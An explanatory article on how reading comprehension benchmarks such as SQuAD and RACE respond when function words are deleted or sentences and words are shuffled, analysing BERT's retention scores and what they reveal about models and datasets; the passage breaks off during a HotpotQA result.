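# Machine reading comprehension with function words deleted and sentences shuffled: what the results show about models and benchmarks

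## Reading comprehension tests and the ways of corrupting a text

Machine reading comprehension is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program receives a passage and a question about it, and has to produce the answer. Researchers use the task to measure how well a program understands what it reads, much as schools use comprehension exercises. *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) postulates that any person or system that can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it. But a real test has only a fixed set of questions, and a question that seems to demand careful reading often contains a cue that leads to the answer without it.

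One way to look for such cues is to corrupt the passage and ask the same question again. An experimenter deletes the function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of", "not" and "she") or shuffles the sentences, then checks whether the answer changes. Often it stays the same. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) tried twelve such corruptions on ten tests, and they treat unchanged answers mainly as evidence about the tests. This result could also be evidence about the models, or about English, which may carry most of its information more than once.

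### What the tests ask

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the best-known test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), from 536 Wikipedia articles. They paid online workers to read a paragraph, write up to five questions about it in their own words, and highlight the answer to each. The web page disabled copying and pasting to discourage questions that just repeated the text. The workers wrote almost 108,000 questions. Other workers also answered the questions reserved for evaluation, so each of those has at least three reference answers to compare with a system's answer. The task is extractive question answering, which means the answer must be a stretch of words copied from the passage. For example, a paragraph on the weather describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the reference answer is "gravity".

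In SQuAD 1.1, the version most studies use, the answer is always somewhere in the paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) points out that a program therefore only has to pick the words that seem most related to the question, without checking that the text supports them. The paper's new version, SQuAD 2.0, keeps the old questions and adds 53,775 that the paragraph cannot answer, though each paragraph contains something that looks like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker wrote a question asking for the name of the 1937 treaty. A program gets full marks on such a question if it abstains and zero if it gives any answer.

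About half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100. If a system abstains whenever the text is badly corrupted, its score on corrupted text would fall to about 50 on SQuAD 2.0 but to nearly zero on SQuAD 1.1.

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) is a multiple-choice test with 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options in the examiner's own words, and the score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. Random guessing scores 25%. In one story, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman, saying that she can't afford the postage. She later explains that she had already learned the news from signs on the envelope. When asked why she returned the letter, a program that matches words would probably choose the option that she had no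 money, but the right answer is that she already knew what the letter said. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) still lists RACE among the benchmarks for newer systems.

### Exact match and F1

Extractive answers need a scoring rule, because two people who agree on the answer may highlight slightly different words. SQuAD has two. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let precision P be the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R the share of the reference's words that also occur in the system's answer. Then

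F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case where one person chose "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the longer phrase is the reference and the shorter one is the system's answer. Exact match and F1 both first strip out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", which leaves four words in the reference and two in the answer. Both words of the answer occur in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has two other words that the answer lacks, so recall is 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. When a question has several references, the highest F1 is used, and the reported figure is the average over all questions.

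F1 takes no notice of word order within the answer, so "trough monsoon" would also have scored 0.67.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Many of the early corruption experiments used BERT, a neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its training has two stages. In pretraining, on text from books and Wikipedia, the network learns to predict the original word pieces at a selected 15% of positions, most of them hidden, and to classify whether one stretch of text really followed another or came from a random place in the collection. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a single dataset. For SQuAD, the input is a single sequence containing the question and the passage, and the network computes a vector T_i for each word i. Fine-tuning adds only a start vector S and an end vector E. The probability that the answer starts at word i is exp(S·T_i) divided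 by the sum of exp(S·T_j) over all words j in the passage. Replacing S with E gives the probability that the answer ends at word i. The prediction is the span from i to j, with j not before i, that has the highest S·T_i + E·T_j. Training on SQuAD's examples adjusts S, E and all the existing parameters (340 million in the larger BERT) to make the correct start and end more probable, and takes about half an hour on Google's specialised hardware.

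Prompting a large language model involves no such training and changes none of its parameters. The experimenter gives the model an instruction, the passage and the question, and reads the answer it generates. Unlike a BERT model fine-tuned on some 87,600 SQuAD examples, a prompted model has not adjusted to the habits of the dataset's question writers, at least not at this step. The prompt can also state that the text is scrambled. However, a model that answers in full sentences scores badly on exact match even when it is right.

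Order mattered to Devlin and colleagues, who considered it critical to pretrain BERT on whole documents rather than on collections of shuffled sentences. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another or was picked at random from elsewhere. But a random sentence usually differs in topic too, and a network can often spot it from the topic alone.

### Scores above the human line

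Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that a system from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on SQuAD's exact-match measure in January 2018, against 82.304 for people. Microsoft scored 82.650 the same month, according to the World Economic Forum's *These robots beat humans in the Stanford reading test* (2018). That October an ensemble of BERT models scored 87.4 on exact match and 93.2 on F1, above the human scores of 82.3 and 91.2. People stayed ahead a little longer on SQuAD 2.0. The best system in the paper that introduced it had an F1 of 66.3, against 89.5 for people. Stanford University's leaderboard shows a BERT-based system narrowly ahead of people on both measures on 20 March 2019.

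Hardly anyone in the field concluded that computers now read better than people. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) pointed out that the human readers had about 24 seconds per question and were paid about six cents for each. It quoted the computational linguist Yoav Goldberg, who said that the human score was meant to check the quality of the dataset. The way Rajpurkar and colleagues computed that score supports his point. They took one worker's answer to each question as the prediction and compared it with the other workers' answers. Most mismatches came from starting or ending a phrase in a different place, so a program can beat the human score by learning where people usually start and end their answers.

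Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the field, argued in a post carried by The Next Web that SQuAD shows machines can highlight relevant text, but not whether they understand it. Quanta Magazine put the question of understanding to Sam Bowman in its October 2019 article *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, shortly after machines had outscored humans on his own set of language tests. Bowman thought BERT had learned something substantial about language, but was "definitely not understanding English in a comprehensive and robust way".

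### One passage, corrupted four ways

Corruption experiments test which parts of a passage a high score depends on. Here is an invented 27-word passage, first intact and then after four corruptions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Intact | Ines sailed to Vik. A mechanic repaired the engine but not the mast. She sailed to Moss. In August a dentist outbid a teacher for the boat. |
| Function words deleted | Ines sailed Vik. mechanic repaired engine mast. sailed Moss. August dentist outbid teacher boat. |
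| Sentences shuffled | She sailed to Moss. In August a dentist outbid a teacher for the boat. Ines sailed to Vik. A mechanic repaired the engine but not the mast. |
| Words shuffled within sentences | to Vik sailed Ines. the mast repaired mechanic not engine a but the. Moss sailed she to. teacher the outbid a boat August for dentist in a. |
| All words shuffled | the a sailed August mast to not Moss dentist the for she engine a Ines repaired but Vik teacher to boat in mechanic outbid the sailed a |

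Authors often describe the milder corruptions as content-preserving, since the content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) are all still there. Whether the content survives depends on the question. This is what a careful reader could get from each version:

| Question | Intact | Function words deleted | Sentences shuffled | Words shuffled within sentences | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
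| In which month did people bid for the boat? | August | August | August | August | August |
| Who got the boat? | a dentist | a dentist | a dentist | dentist or teacher | almost anyone |
| What did the mechanic repair? | the engine | engine and mast, it seems | the engine | engine or mast | unclear |
| Where did Ines sail first? | Vik | Vik | Moss, on the face of it | Vik | Vik or Moss |

The question about the month can still be answered after every corruption, because the passage names only one month. Gardner and colleagues describe the same flaw in real datasets. If a passage contains only one year, a reader can answer a "what year" question just by finding it.

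The repair question is at the other extreme. If the sentence had said that the mechanic repaired not the engine but the mast, the right answer would be the opposite. Deleting the function words turns both versions into "mechanic repaired engine mast", so no reader, human or machine, can answer correctly for both except by luck.

Sugawara and colleagues delete the function words on NLTK's stopword list, a fixed list of very common words that comes with the Python toolkit. It contains "not", "before" and "after" as well as "the". An average SQuAD 1.1 passage has 147.6 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and deleting the listed words removes 50.8 of them, about a third. In RACE it removes about 41%. Words with a logical role, such as "not", "no", "if", "all" and "than", make up only 2.1 tokens of a SQuAD passage. Most of the deleted words are therefore ones like "the" and "of", whose loss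 is harmless, but occasionally a deletion reverses the meaning. An average score over thousands of questions will mostly reflect the harmless deletions.

Sentence shuffling has a similar limit. Lai and colleagues estimate that 11.9% of SQuAD questions and 25.8% of RACE questions require reasoning over several sentences. Shuffling would therefore lower even a perfect reader's SQuAD score only slightly, and not every question that combines two sentences depends on their order.

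The details of a corruption also affect its severity. Sugawara and colleagues replaced each deleted word with a placeholder, which preserved the number and positions of the missing words. In extractive tests, the model copies its answer from the passage, so they had to keep the reference answer intact when they shuffled words. They did this by cutting the text into blocks as long as the answer and shuffling the blocks. If the answer has four words, each four-word block keeps its word order, and much of the local grammar survives. Word shuffling can therefore disrupt a passage much less than it does in the last row of the first table.

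Other corruptions in their catalogue are narrower, deleting only pronouns or only causal words such as "because", or replacing numbers with random ones. Harsher ones keep only the function words, keep only the sentences that share the most words with the question, or replace each word with a code for its part of speech. One leaves the passage unchanged and cuts the question down to its question word, so that "Who got the boat?" becomes "Who?".

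### Three readings of an unchanged answer

Suppose a system answers "the engine" both on the intact passage and after the function words are deleted. It may be choosing the first noun after the verb. If so, it ignores "not" and would also answer "the engine" if the passage said that the mechanic had repaired not the engine but the mast. The fault is in the model, because it ignores a word that can change the answer, and the intact passage happened not to expose this.

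If a system still answers "August" after the passage is scrambled, that is no evidence of such a fault. A person who understood every word of the original passage would give the same answer to the scrambled version, because the question can be answered without grammar or order. A test full of such questions can't show whether a system has mastered either.

"Who got the boat?" does depend on who outbid whom, but a reader can still tell from "dentist outbid teacher" after the deletion, because English word order shows who won. Information can survive a sentence shuffle in the same way. The shuffled passage opens with "She", which suggests that an earlier sentence named her, and if the original had read "Then she sailed to Moss", a careful reader could have put the two voyages back in order. In these cases the answer is unchanged because the remaining words still contain the information needed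 to find it. Sugawara and colleagues also allow that a reader may guess the missing words from their surroundings and then use them. If so, the question did require those words, even though the reader could still answer it after they were deleted.

A model that keeps, say, 90% of its original score on corrupted text may be ignoring information that matters, but the score also includes questions that don't require the lost information and cases where the redundancy of ordinary language lets the model recover it. Interpreting the score requires determining how much each of these contributes.

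## Corrupting the passage given to a trained model

In the simplest design, the experimenter trains a model on ordinary text and corrupts only the test passages. Sugawara and colleagues did this with ten reading comprehension benchmarks. They fine-tuned BERT-large on each benchmark's training examples, then measured its score on held-out questions with everything intact and under each of their twelve corruptions.

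Five of the tests are extractive: the two versions of SQuAD; CoQA, where the questions form a conversation; DuoRC, which is about movies; and HotpotQA, where many questions require combining facts from several sentences, and the relevant paragraphs are mixed with distracting ones. The multiple-choice tests are RACE; MCTest, which uses short stories; MultiRC, where several options can be right; ARC, which has science questions; and SWAG, where the model reads one sentence and picks the most likely next event. BERT was also trained on RACE before being fine-tuned on ARC, MCTest and MultiRC.

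Each corruption removes the information needed for one skill. The last column below gives BERT's average retention over the ten tests, meaning the share of its original score that it kept.

| Corruption | Skill | Average retention |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the question word of the question | Recognizing the rest of the question | 53.2% |
| Keep only function words | Recognizing content words | 51.4% |
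| Keep only content words | Recognizing function words | 89.2% |
| Replace words with part-of-speech codes | Recognizing vocabulary | 47.4% |
| Keep only the sentences most similar to the question | Attending to the whole passage | 69.6% |
| Shuffle all words | Recognizing word order | 61.6% |
| Shuffle words within sentences | Grasping how a sentence's parts combine | 78.5% |
| Shuffle sentences | Understanding relations between sentences | 95.4% |
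| Replace numbers with random ones | Arithmetic | 97.2% |
| Delete logical words | Explicit logical reasoning | 98.7% |
| Delete pronouns | Working out what pronouns refer to | 99.1% |
| Delete causal words | Reasoning about explicit causes | 99.6% |

Sugawara and colleagues made an exception for the part-of-speech codes and also trained BERT on coded text, because its training data would otherwise not have contained the codes.

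### What an unchanged answer proves

The study counts a question as solvable without a given skill if the model answers it correctly both before and after a corruption that removes what the skill needs. Formally, the condition is f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, where x is the question with its passage, y is the reference answer, f(x) is the model's answer and σ(x) is the corrupted input.

The conclusion is only that there is some way to get from the corrupted text to the right answer, so one model that finds the answer is enough to show it. It doesn't matter whether other models or human readers would find it the same way.

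A wrong answer after the corruption shows only that this model failed without the missing features. Another model might have succeeded. Suppose a model has learned that the answer to "What is it called?" usually follows the words "known as". Deleting the function words removes "as", and the model may fail even though its method involved very little grammar.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) give a similar warning about baselines that see only part of the input. They worked with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one dataset they constructed, each sentence contained a code word, and only the two code words together revealed the label. A model that sees one sentence can do no better than chance, which makes the dataset look sound, but a model that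 sees both can score 100% using only the code words.

They found a milder version in SNLI, a large collection of real sentence pairs. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, often an uninformative word such as "camera", raised this to 74.6%. The model could now solve 15% of the pairs that had previously looked hard.

The solvability rule also applies only to questions that the model answered correctly on the intact text. That includes most of SQuAD 1.1, where BERT had an F1 of 91.5. On ARC, BERT answered 52.7% of the questions correctly, so the method can't assess the other 47.3%, which are presumably harder.

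The rule also miscounts lucky guesses. If BERT got no useful information from corrupted RACE passages and picked one of the four options at random, it would still be right on about a quarter of the questions it had solved before, and the rule would count these as solvable without the skill.

The published results are average scores, which don't show whether a model still solves the same questions. If a score falls from 90 to 80 on a test of 100 questions, the model may have lost ten correct answers, or it may have lost fifteen and gained five. Retention is therefore an upper limit on the share of originally solved questions that the model still solves.

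Even when a model's right answer genuinely survives corruption of the passage, that doesn't show how the model reads an intact one. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edits the context of natural language inference examples so that partial-input models get them wrong by design. Models with the full input got most of these examples right, so they were using the context even though the dataset often didn't require it. The paper calls successful partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". The same caution seems right for corrupted passages, since BERT may use grammar when it is there and fall back on keywords when it isn't.

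### Which corruptions hurt

These are BERT's scores on the extractive tests (F1) and RACE (accuracy). The rows for part-of-speech codes and most similar sentences are left out.

| Version of the input | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | CoQA | DuoRC | HotpotQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 91.5 | 81.9 | 77.4 | 58.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 |
| Causal words deleted | 91.2 | 81.8 | 77.3 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
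| Pronouns deleted | 91.2 | 81.8 | 76.5 | 57.0 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Logical words deleted | 91.0 | 80.6 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 67.7 |
| Random numbers | 89.5 | 78.7 | 75.9 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| Sentences shuffled | 90.3 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 66.8 |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 73.5 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 56.2 | 62.0 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 62.1 | 64.4 | 53.0 | 35.9 | 43.1 | 59.7 |
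| All words shuffled | 35.9 | 52.4 | 29.8 | 25.4 | 23.6 | 51.7 |
| Function words only | 17.4 | 50.2 | 53.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 43.2 |
| Question word only | 15.2 | 50.1 | 20.1 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 56.7 |

On SQuAD 1.1, BERT's score drops by 1.2 points when the passage's sentences are shuffled, 10.8 when its function words are deleted, 29.4 when the words within each sentence are shuffled, and 55.6 when all the words in the passage are shuffled. Sentence order therefore has little effect on BERT's performance but word order has a large one, so BERT does not treat a SQuAD passage as an unordered bag of words.

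Chance variation between shuffles is too small to matter. Sugawara and colleagues averaged five runs with different random seeds. The variance was at most 0.4 for the tests in the table, a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. It was 0.1 for sentence shuffling on SQuAD 1.1, so even the loss of 1.2 points there is probably real.

One reason for this small loss is that most SQuAD questions require only one sentence. Shuffling could still have hurt BERT if it had learned to look for answers in a particular part of the passage. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested for this. A BERT model trained on all of SQuAD 1.1 had an F1 of 88.7 on questions with the answer in the first sentence and 88.6 on the rest. When it was trained only on the 28,263 questions whose answers are in the first sentence, about a third of the training set, it scored 85.8 on first-sentence questions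 and 12.1 on the others. BERT readily learns to use position as a cue when the training answers are all in the same place, so its tolerance of shuffled sentences on SQuAD is partly a result of how widely the answers are spread in the training set.

Sentence shuffling lowers BERT's score most on HotpotQA, where it loses 15.6% of its score, compared with an average of 4.6% across the datasets (5.1% without SWAG, which has only one sentence to shuffle). The large loss is consistent with HotpotQA's design, since its questions often combine several sentences, but it doesn't show that BERT had been following how one sentence leads to the next. HotpotQA passages average 1,206.5 tokens and 47.8 sentences, and BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, so Sugawara and colleagues split longer passages into overlapping windows. Shuffling can put two sentences that belong together into different windows,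 or move a "he" into distracting paragraphs far from the name it refers to.

In the second-last row, BERT still scores 53.0 on CoQA when only the story's function words are left, the same as when all the words are kept but shuffled within their sentences. Sugawara and colleagues point out that 19.8% of CoQA questions have yes or no as the answer, but these can account for at most 20 of the 53 points. Points may also come from the previous question and its answer, which the researchers included in the input so that BERT could follow the conversation.

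### Rare words and small effects

Deleting the logical, pronoun or causal words has almost no effect on any of the tests. But some tests have few such words to delete, so their results are weak evidence that BERT doesn't need logic, pronouns or causes to answer the questions. An average SQuAD 1.1 passage has only about two logical words, 2.3 pronouns and 1.4 causal words, and for a third of the questions the passage has no causal word. Since a passage has nearly six sentences, the one that contains the answer usually has no logical word. In SWAG, only 7.3% of the questions have a logical word anywhere in the text.

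The list of causal words is also crude. It consists of "as", "because", "cause", "since", "therefore" and "why", and most uses of "as" in an encyclopedia ("known as", "as well as") are not causal.

Pronouns are too common in some of the tests for scarcity to explain why deleting them has so little effect. DuoRC has 49.4 pronouns per passage, CoQA 19.7 and RACE 19.4, yet deleting them lowers the score by only 2.5%, 1.2% and 0.7%, respectively. Either the questions seldom depend on what the pronouns refer to, or BERT can usually infer it from the other words.

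On SQuAD 1.1, the three deletions lowered the score by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 points, while deleting all the function words lowered it by 10.8. Most of that larger drop must therefore come from losing words like "the", "of" and "in", losing many words at once, or the way the experimenters deleted them.

### What the corruptions leave in place

Sugawara and colleagues replaced each deleted word with the symbol BERT uses for unknown words. This symbol almost never appears when BERT processes ordinary text, because BERT breaks rare words into familiar pieces. After the deletion, it makes up a third of a SQuAD passage. Some of the lost points may be due to this difference between training and test inputs, called a distribution shift, and not to the missing words. Consistent with this, BERT lost less on most of the tests when it had also trained on passages without function words.

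The placeholders also show how many words were deleted and where. In the invented passage about the boat, "repaired the engine but not the mast" becomes "repaired _ engine _ _ _ mast", while "repaired the engine and the mast" would become "repaired _ engine _ _ mast". A model could in principle tell the two apart by counting the gaps, which would be impossible if the words were deleted without placeholders. Punctuation also stays in place, so the model can still identify where clauses and sentences end.

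NLTK's stopword list includes negations, personal pronouns and words such as "more", "few", "up" and "down". The content-words-only test therefore removes most of the words that the three narrower deletions remove.

An example from CoQA shows how the deletion can change a model's answer. A brown-haired lady first puts out corn for a hungry squirrel ("She put some corn out for the squirrel to eat") and later starts giving it peanuts. Asked what the lady put out for the squirrel, BERT answered "corn" on the intact story and "peanuts" after the deletion. The deletion removed "she" from the sentence about corn, while the sentence about peanuts still named the lady. A careful reader would probably still have chosen corn, because the sentence about corn kept the word "put".

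In the extractive tests, the word shuffles could make the answer easier to pick out. Sugawara and colleagues shuffled blocks of words as long as the answer, keeping the answer whole but cutting the rest of the text at arbitrary points. For example, one SQuAD question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858. The answer, "Saint Bernadette Soubirous", stays intact, but other names in the passage may be split.

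RACE passages contain no answer that has to stay whole when the text is shuffled, so the shuffles were probably harsher than on SQuAD. Yet BERT lost a smaller share of its score on RACE.

### Allowing for what a model scores without the passage

Shuffling the words within sentences lowers BERT's score on RACE from 68.8% to 59.7%, so it keeps 87% of its original score. On SQuAD 1.1 it keeps 68%. This suggests that word order matters much less on RACE.

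Without a passage, a model has nothing to copy from on an extractive test, so it would score zero. On RACE, random guessing gives 25%, and BERT got 41.0% when Sugawara and colleagues removed the passage. One RACE question asks for the completion of "People who are fond of literature are those that". The right option is "have much interest in reading", and the others are about keeping many books, going to libraries every day and buying expensive books. Anyone can guess this without the passage, so the fact that BERT chose the right option both before and after the function words were deleted is very little evidence about function words.

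A fairer comparison subtracts such a floor from both scores. If o is the original score, c the score after corruption and b the floor, then

retention above the floor = (c − b) / (o − b).

For the within-sentence shuffle and a floor of 25, this is 34.7 / 43.8, or 79%. With the passage-free score of 41.0 as the floor, it is 18.7 / 27.8, or 67%. The same calculation for the other corruptions gives:

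| Corruption | RACE, raw | RACE, above chance | RACE, above passage-free score | SQuAD 1.1, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences shuffled | 97% | 95% | 93% | 99% |
| Content words only | 90% | 84% | 76% | 88% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 87% | 79% | 67% | 68% |
| All words shuffled | 75% | 61% | 38% | 39% |
| Function words only | 63% | 42% | 8% | 19% |

RACE's apparent advantage disappears. For both word shuffles, its retention above the passage-free score is within a point of SQuAD's raw retention. The match is this close partly by coincidence, because the shuffles were not quite the same. With function words deleted, RACE loses more than SQuAD. The correction is even larger on ARC, where BERT scores 40.3% without the passage. There, it lowers retention under the within-sentence shuffle from 88% to 49%.

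The averages over all ten tests are raw, so they overstate how well BERT performs on corrupted passages. When words are shuffled within sentences, its scores fall by an average of 11.8% on the five multiple-choice tests and 31.2% on the five extractive tests, so the overall figure of 21.5% mixes two scales.

Even 41.0 may be too low a floor, because it comes from a model trained with passages and tested without them. *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead removed the passages from the training examples and then tested BERT-large on the ordinary test. The model got 48.1% on the middle-school part of RACE and 51.5% on the high-school part, against 75.6% and 64.7% after normal training. The passages were there at test time, so these aren't strictly passage-free scores, but the model had never learned to use passages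 for this task. If the floor were 50, retention would be only about 52% under the within-sentence shuffle and about 9% under the full word shuffle.

Subtracting any floor gives only an approximate answer, because it assumes that BERT still gets right the questions it can answer without the passage, however the text is changed. A garbled passage might cause BERT to get some of those questions wrong. Checking this would require comparing its answers question by question.

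### How abstaining props up the SQuAD 2.0 score

Under the same within-sentence shuffle, BERT seems to do better on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1, with 79% retention compared with 68%. This is surprising because SQuAD 2.0 is supposed to be harder. Sugawara and colleagues explain the result in an appendix, where they separate the 5,928 questions that have an answer in the passage from the 5,945 that don't.

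| Version of the input | Answerable | Unanswerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 82.6 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| Sentences shuffled | 78.4 | 81.9 | 80.3 |
| Content words only | 65.6 | 81.2 | 73.5 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 38.8 | 90.2 | 64.6 |
| All words shuffled | 9.1 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Function words only | 0.4 | 99.6 | 50.1 |

(Some totals differ from the main results by up to 0.4 points.)

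On the answerable questions, the within-sentence shuffle cuts F1 from 82.6 to 38.8, or 47% of its original value. The score on unanswerable questions rises by more than ten points because BERT abstains more often when the text is garbled, not because it has become better at spotting them. Abstaining is always right on that half of the test, so when only the function words remain, BERT abstains almost every time and scores 50.1 overall.

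The solvability rule is unreliable for these questions. If BERT abstains on both the intact and the shuffled passage, the rule counts the question as solvable without word order. But BERT can abstain on a jumbled passage without any careful reading, even when the intact passage contains a tempting wrong answer that can take careful reading to reject.

Abstaining on a shuffled passage may also not be a mistake. If the passage no longer supports any answer, a cautious reader should abstain, but the scoring keeps the original reference answer and awards zero. On SQuAD 1.1, where BERT has to answer, it finds many answers in shuffled passages. The 38.8 on SQuAD 2.0 therefore probably reflects some questions that BERT could have answered but abstained on, as well as those it could no longer answer.

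### Sentence order in longer passages

SQuAD's passages are short, so it is not a demanding test of sentence order. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) used five extractive tests, two of which have passages of more than 700 words. The five were SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA (trivia questions paired with Wikipedia documents), Natural Questions (Google searches paired with Wikipedia paragraphs), QuAC (a conversation about a Wikipedia article) and NewsQA (CNN stories). They converted all five to the SQuAD 2.0 format, including unanswerable questions, and fine-tuned BERT-base, a smaller BERT with 110 million parameters, on the intact training passages. They then shuffled the sentences in each test passage.

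| Test | Words per passage | F1, intact | F1, sentences shuffled | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 88% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 120 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 93% |
| QuAC | 395 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 97% |
| NewsQA | 709 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 80% |
| TriviaQA | 746 | 58.7 | 38.7 | 66% |

Sen and Saffari conclude that for many questions a model doesn't need to understand the structure of a paragraph. They also suggest that shuffling sentences does more harm in longer passages, because scores fall most on the two tests with the longest passages.

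Passage length can't fully explain the losses. Natural Questions has the shortest passages but loses 12%, more than SQuAD or QuAC. DuoRC, in the study by Sugawara and colleagues, has passages of 691 tokens and loses only 4%. QuAC's tiny loss means little, because the model's F1 on its answerable questions was only about 20 with intact passages, which left little room for a drop.

Shuffling could do more harm to long passages because of the model's reading window. Sen and Saffari's model reads at most 384 tokens at a time, so it has to take TriviaQA and NewsQA passages in several pieces, and a shuffle changes which sentences it sees together. The model may also rely on position. News stories tend to begin with the main facts, and if the answers in NewsQA cluster near the top, a model may have learned to look there. Sen and Saffari take their results as evidence that the models do not rely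 on position. For SQuAD, Ko and colleagues support this view with nearly identical scores for first-sentence and later answers. But a loss of a third on TriviaQA is what one would expect from a model that does rely on position. Comparing answers that moved far with answers that stayed near their original place would help to settle the question.

The results of the two studies also differ on SQuAD 2.0. Shuffling the sentences lowers the score of Sen and Saffari's model by 5.1 points, but in the main results of Sugawara and colleagues the drop is only 1.2. Both studies trained for two passes through the data, 24 examples at a time, with the same learning rate and the same 384-token limit. But Sugawara and colleagues used the larger version of BERT, which may be better at connecting a sentence to its context after that context has moved.

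Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap. A SQuAD 2.0 system abstains when its best answer doesn't outscore no answer by a chosen threshold. Sugawara and colleagues report the best F1 that the evaluation script can obtain, which means choosing the most favourable threshold after the fact. If shuffled passages make the model abstain more often, a new threshold can partly compensate. Sen and Saffari mention no such adjustment. The larger BERT lost 4.2 points on the answerable questions and gained 2.0 on the unanswerable ones, so its small overall loss partly reflects more frequent abstention. Sen and Saffari don't report results separately for the two kinds of question. Without both models' results under the same scoring, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to model size.

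## Training models on corrupted text

When a model trained on ordinary text scores lower on corrupted passages, part of the drop may come from distribution shift rather than missing information. To separate the two, an experimenter can train a new model on passages corrupted in the same way as the test passages. This reduces the distribution shift, so any drop that remains is more likely to come from missing information.

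Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and shuffling the words within each sentence. Three of their tasks involve pairs of sentences. MNLI is a natural language inference test. In QNLI, which is built from SQuAD, the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In PAWS, it must decide whether two sentences made of nearly the same words mean the same thing. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

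| Task | Trained and tested on intact text | Trained on intact, tested on shuffled | Trained and tested on shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1 | 68.1 | 80.0 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 81.1 | 87.5 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 62.2 | 65.2 |

On MNLI, shuffling the words in the test sentences lowers the score by 18 points, but training on shuffled sentences recovers 12 of those points, so about two-thirds of the loss was due to distribution shift. On PAWS, the score falls by 32 points and training recovers only 3. Many PAWS pairs differ mainly in word order, so shuffling removes the information the task depends on, and training cannot restore it.

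### Reading tests after retraining

Sugawara and colleagues retrained BERT-large for three of their twelve corruptions. On intact SQuAD 1.1 passages its F1 was 91.5.

| Corruption | SQuAD 1.1, trained on intact | SQuAD 1.1, retrained | Average retention on ten tests, trained on intact | Average retention, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 80.7 | 85.4 | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 62.1 | 82.4 | 78.5% | 91.8% |
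| All words shuffled | 35.9 | 68.0 | 61.6% | 80.1% |

Training on corrupted text reduces the drop in SQuAD 1.1 scores from 29.4 points to 9.1 when words are shuffled within sentences. When function words are deleted, the drop shrinks from 10.8 points to 6.1, even though the experimenters also deleted the punctuation this time. Much of what looked like dependence on grammar was difficulty with unfamiliar input.

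The retrained scores are lower bounds on what a model can achieve without the missing features, since a larger or better-trained model might score higher. Sugawara and colleagues describe them as upper bounds.

On RACE, the retrained models scored 58.4% with content words only and 59.2% with words shuffled within sentences, slightly less than the model that had never trained on corrupted text (62.0% and 59.7%). Sugawara and colleagues report that the training did not converge in the four passes they allowed. These two results are weak evidence about RACE, but the averages include them.

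Si and colleagues partly fill the gap with the reverse experiment, training BERT on passages with all their words shuffled and testing it on intact ones. Its accuracy was 63.2% on the middle-school part of RACE and 56.6% on the high-school part, compared with 75.6% and 64.7% after normal training. Models trained without passages scored 48.1% and 51.5%. Relative to those scores, training on shuffled passages preserved 55% of the benefit of normal training on the middle-school part and 39% on the high-school part. BERT can thus learn something useful about answering RACE questions from passages that no person could read, but much less than it learns from intact ones.

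The effect varied a lot between tests. The same treatment lowered scores by 1.2 points on MCScript, which asks about everyday activities, and by 16 points on DREAM, which uses dialogues.

### When the shuffle gives away the answer

On HotpotQA, a model trained and tested on text with the words shuffled within each sentence had an F1 of 66.8, higher than the 63.6 of the ordinary model on intact text. That score is implausibly high, since random reordering shouldn't make a question easier.

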